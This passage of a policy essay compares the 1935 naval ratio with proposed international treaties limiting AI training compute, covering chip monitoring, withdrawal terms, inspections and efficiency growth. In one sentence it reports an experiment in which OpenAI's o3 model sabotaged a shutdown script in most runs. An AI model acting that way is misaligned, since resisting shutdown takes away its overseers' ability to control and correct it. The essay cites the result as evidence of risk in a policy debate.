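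To make these limits enforceable, the draft would give parties 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s and bring it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, they would need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a smaller, unmonitored cluster could not easily break the ban. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, because otherwise the same number of operations would produce a more capable model every year.

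The United States and China would form the first Executive Council. Each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body, and together they could amend the treaty. Other parties could only recommend amendments.

Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed outside the treaty. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing power in member countries, though Scher and colleagues mention that parties could stop this too. If credible evidence showed that an outsider was working towards superintelligence, a party could impose sanctions, sabotage the project, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb the facilities. The other parties would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

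A newcomer that joined could buy chips with a presumption of approval and use them under supervision. Chipmaking machines would be harder to get, since the Council would have to approve each transfer and would consider the risk that the buyer would later leave.

Britain offered Germany nearly the opposite in 1935, a large quota and no inspectors. Under the draft, a newcomer would have the same training ceiling as the United States and China, which is formally the equality of rights that German delegates demanded at Geneva. But the leaders would start ahead, because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. The owners of those models could keep using them, while a newcomer could not train an equivalent. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, which reduces this advantage.

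The draft would prevent the most likely kind of separate deal. No party could sell chips to an outsider without permission from the technical body, so either the United States or China could block a sale by the other. But if those two agreed on special terms for an outsider, they could amend the treaty to allow the deal without a vote by the other parties. The other parties could then make the same complaint against both governments that France made against Britain in 1935.

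Scher and colleagues argue that limits must cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they explain why the draft is so severe on outsiders.

Governments outside the Council may see the treaty as a way to preserve the leaders' position. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one account that Hatz cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Hatz also describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal to share the benefits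 of AI widely but withhold chips and other inputs from countries that did not take part. Sharing gives newcomers a better reason to join, although the members would still decide what to share.

### A treaty that members can leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers what would end such a treaty. He assumes China and the NATO countries sign, but some countries with much weaker, though still significant, AI programmes do not. He also assumes signatories have no technical means of shutting down one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

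Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions under which members could safely raise the ceiling on training. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously well behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the members would need to be free to act within that time. Four months is a short notice period for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements.

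Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier. He cites the relative success of the Washington treaty and the disputes over withdrawals from nuclear treaties.

Scher and colleagues would make leaving much harder. A party would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines before it left. Even after it left, other parties could attack its facilities if it worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would have members stop a dangerous outsider, whereas Finke wants members to be able to stay ahead of it.

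Withdrawal is a drastic way to respond to an outsider's progress. The escalator clauses in the London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 let a party exceed a limit in response to an outsider while remaining bound by the rest of the treaty. Finke envisages gradual increases in the training ceiling, but only when the agreed safety conditions are met. An AI treaty could add an escalator clause for outsiders, though the events of 1938 suggest a danger. After the United States used the 1936 treaty's clause against Japan, the higher battleship limit applied to Germany as well.

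### The objection that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States should not negotiate limits at all. They give two reasons why China would want limits: American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it, and China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

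They compare this with the Treaty of Versailles, whose other parties knew that Germany was breaking it and did nothing effective. They also doubt that anyone could verify an AI treaty, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and they argue that computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. Instead, they want the United States to race ahead and press its allies to help deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise.

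The best reply is that enforcing a limit on training would require much of the same information as enforcing export controls. To keep chips from China, American officials must find out where chips go, who owns them and who rents time on them. If chips are too hard to track for a treaty, they are also too hard to track for export controls. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how chips are smuggled through Singapore and how Chinese organisations seek restricted chips through cloud services.

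The reply is incomplete. An export official can stop a shipment without entering China, but a treaty inspector would have to visit Chinese data centres and learn what the chips there were doing. China also makes some AI chips of its own, which would not appear in foreign sales records. Scher and colleagues propose permanent on-site inspectors for the first problem and factory monitoring for the second, both of which would require China's consent.

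The comparison with Versailles also counts against a policy of denial. Part V was a one-sided restriction that Germany evaded and then repudiated, and export controls are one-sided too. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that put the half-life of the West's hold on key technologies at five to ten years. If China had its own supply by then, it would be a powerful outsider bound by no agreed limits. Dodge and Hochberg would presumably answer that the United States should use those years to get further ahead.

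Dodge and Hochberg's point about relative gains is stronger. A fixed ceiling favours countries that are behind, and the United States would give up part of its lead. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the next models would be. Dodge and Hochberg take the danger seriously, citing a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such capabilities is very important, but they trust the United States to deny them to others more than they trust an agreement.

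### An illustration: 35 percent of a leader's computing power

Suppose a leading country agreed that a newcomer could have up to 35 percent as much computing power for training AI as the leader has. No government has proposed this, and the example only shows how the 1935 ratio would work with a technology that improves quickly. If the leader starts with 100 units, the newcomer's ceiling starts at 35.

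As in 1935, the newcomer's ceiling rises whenever the leader builds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate the leader would go from 100 units to 500 in a year, and the newcomer could have 175. The newcomer's ceiling would pass 100 units after about eight months. If the leader's computing power only tripled each year, this would take nearly a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's spending on computing was tripling annually and Anthropic's quadrupling, although computing power may grow at a different rate from spending.

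Developers also learn to get the same result from less computing. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a model that needed 100 units needs only 50. Even if its ceiling never rises, a newcomer with 35 units can match what the leader could do at the start with 100 once efficiency has improved by a factor of 100/35, or 2.86, which takes about one and a half doublings.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates of efficiency progress and got 0.92 log points a year, a doubling about every nine months. At that rate, one and a half doublings would take about 14 months, though the paper's range of rates implies anything from 6 to 30. Tadepalli focused mainly on the cost of running models rather than training them, so the figure fits this example only roughly. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that training efficiency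 doubled about every eight months, which gives 12 months.

A newcomer may move faster than either figure suggests, because it can learn from existing models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the training computing later developers need to match a given capability halved every 2 to 2.9 months. At that rate, one and a half halvings would take three to four and a half months. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version objected that the result depended heavily on a few large models that had used computing inefficiently. This weakens the result as a measure of progress at the frontier, but it still applies to newcomers because, as the commenter acknowledged, later developers can match such models with much less computing.

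Other evidence suggests slower progress for developers with little computing power. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that some improvements help more at larger scales. When computing power was held at a very small amount, efficiency doubled only about every 13 months, almost entirely because of one change in model design. At that rate the newcomer would need about 20 months, though a 35 percent ceiling would be much less restrictive than that very small amount.

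The table combines fivefold annual growth in the leader's computing power with Tadepalli's central estimate. It assumes that both countries benefit equally from better algorithms, that the newcomer always uses its full allowance, and that capability depends only on computing power multiplied by efficiency.

| Months | Leader's computing power | Newcomer's ceiling | Newcomer's ceiling adjusted for efficiency gains |
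|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 35 |
| 4 | 171 | 60 | 81 |
| 8 | 292 | 102 | 189 |
| 12 | 500 | 175 | 439 |

On these assumptions, the newcomer reaches the leader's starting capability in about five months. Because the leader is improving too, the newcomer stays about five months behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months without any agreement. A 35 percent ratio could therefore allow a rival to be closer to the frontier than China has been.

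The ratio worked differently for warships because Britain's fleet grew slowly and a ton of new warship added roughly the same fighting strength in 1939 as in 1935. A German fleet at 35 percent of Britain's would have stayed well short of Britain's 1935 strength for many years.

### How far the naval comparison holds

The Admiralty expected Germany to take until 1942 to fill its quota, so Britain had time to respond. An AI newcomer that already has chips may need only months to catch up. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute. Someone who only wants to use an open model can download it the day it is released.

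Building the hardware is slower. A country that already has the chips still needs months to build a large data centre, and making its own advanced chips would take much longer. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines they require. A chip factory, rather than an AI company, is therefore the closest equivalent to a German shipyard. A limit on chips could work over years, as naval limits did, while a limit on models might have to work within weeks.

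Inspectors would also look for different things under an AI treaty. British observers could count German battleships and measure their length, though they missed excess weight on the *Scharnhorst* equal to about a fifth of the declared figure. Large data centres are visible too. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites below 100 to be difficult. Even at a known site, an observer cannot easily tell from outside whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one.

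Inspectors inside could learn more. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could make training impractical. Research is harder to monitor, because a few people with ordinary computers might find a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. If research continued at that pace, the smallest cluster that inspectors had to find would shrink just as quickly.

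They designed their draft for models that could not yet do much AI research. They warn that once models can automate much of that research, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how companies train them. Tadepalli notes that AI companies already report that using AI speeds up their research. A treaty written now would need stronger rules on use than the 2025 draft contains, and the naval treaties offer no guidance on such rules.

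Another difference is that the German state owned its navy, whereas private companies build most frontier models and can rent computing power in several countries. A company cannot join a treaty between states, so its government would have to bind it. For example, after ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply. Governments have some leverage over a company that Britain lacked over the German navy, since the company wants customers, investors and access to foreign markets. But those interests also give companies a reason to lobby against limits or to move work to a country that has none.

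The comparison is weakest on motives. Hitler wanted to conquer territory, and by December 1937 he was ordering battleships that would not fit within the ratio. A Gulf state that wants a new industry, or a European company that wants to sell software, may have good reasons to stay in an agreement that brings it chips and customers, so the collapse of the 1935 agreement is poor evidence of what either would do.

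The German demand for equality is more relevant, because democratic governments made it before Hitler did. A newcomer with peaceful aims could also resent an unequal AI treaty, especially if the leading countries kept models it could not match.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when its two sides differ a great deal, because we can learn from working out why an old policy would fail in a new field. The 35 percent ratio is a good example, since it would be a bad model for AI and the illustration shows why.

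### Questions for a future treaty

Anyone drafting an AI treaty would have to decide whether members must consult one another before dealing with an outsider. Britain gave France no part in the decision of 1935, whereas every nuclear supplier had to consent to the exception for India. These cases favour requiring consent, but only by analogy. There are few such cases, and the dispute over Abyssinia did more than the naval agreement to divide Britain, France and Italy. Because consent takes time, a treaty could let members make provisional deals that lapse unless the others approve them, much as Sir Herbert Samuel suggested in 1935.

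There is better evidence for choosing between a relative and an absolute cap, because researchers have measured how quickly computing power and efficiency grow. A relative cap rises as the leader builds more, while an absolute cap stays fixed but is weakened by better algorithms. If the computing needed for a given result falls by two thirds each year, after three years a run of 10^24 operations can do what once took 27 times as many. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the head of the technical body make immediate emergency changes to the caps that last up to thirty days. Estimates differ on how often drafters would need to revise a cap, but all of them imply that a fixed number would soon be out of date.

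There is also good evidence that a treaty needs inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five international security agreements. One of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors exposed the programme. Even with inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that Iran had broken its nuclear obligations only after an Iranian opposition group revealed the programme in 2002. An AI treaty would therefore need to protect informants as well as admit inspectors, and Scher and colleagues propose offering informants asylum.

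AI inspections are much less certain to work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop ideal chip-monitoring devices that could resist secret tampering by a capable government. Until then, inspections would rely on people at the site.

Finke's four-month notice period for withdrawal is based partly on evidence of how fast companies have built data centres, but the scenario behind it is conjecture. A longer period would give other members more warning, but could keep a member bound while an outsider caught up. The requirement that a departing country give up its chips has even less evidence to support it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Germany left the 1935 agreement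 even though it had no exit clause.

Finally, a newcomer needs a way to join. Scher and colleagues want as many members as possible, but their draft has no article on accession and leaves seats on the Council to negotiation. They suggest that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, follow the rules without signing the treaty, as it does with nuclear inspections. The Atomic Energy Agency's board offers a model for sharing power. Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of its 35 seats, and the members elect the other 22. Wasil and colleagues point out that the agency attracts members by helping them with civil nuclear technology.

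The case for applying this to AI rests on analogy, and the approach has a drawback. If advanced capability earns a country a seat, the country does better to build first and join later, much as Germany began rearming before it negotiated its quota. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date formally removed that reward, but India built weapons anyway and still obtained its exception.
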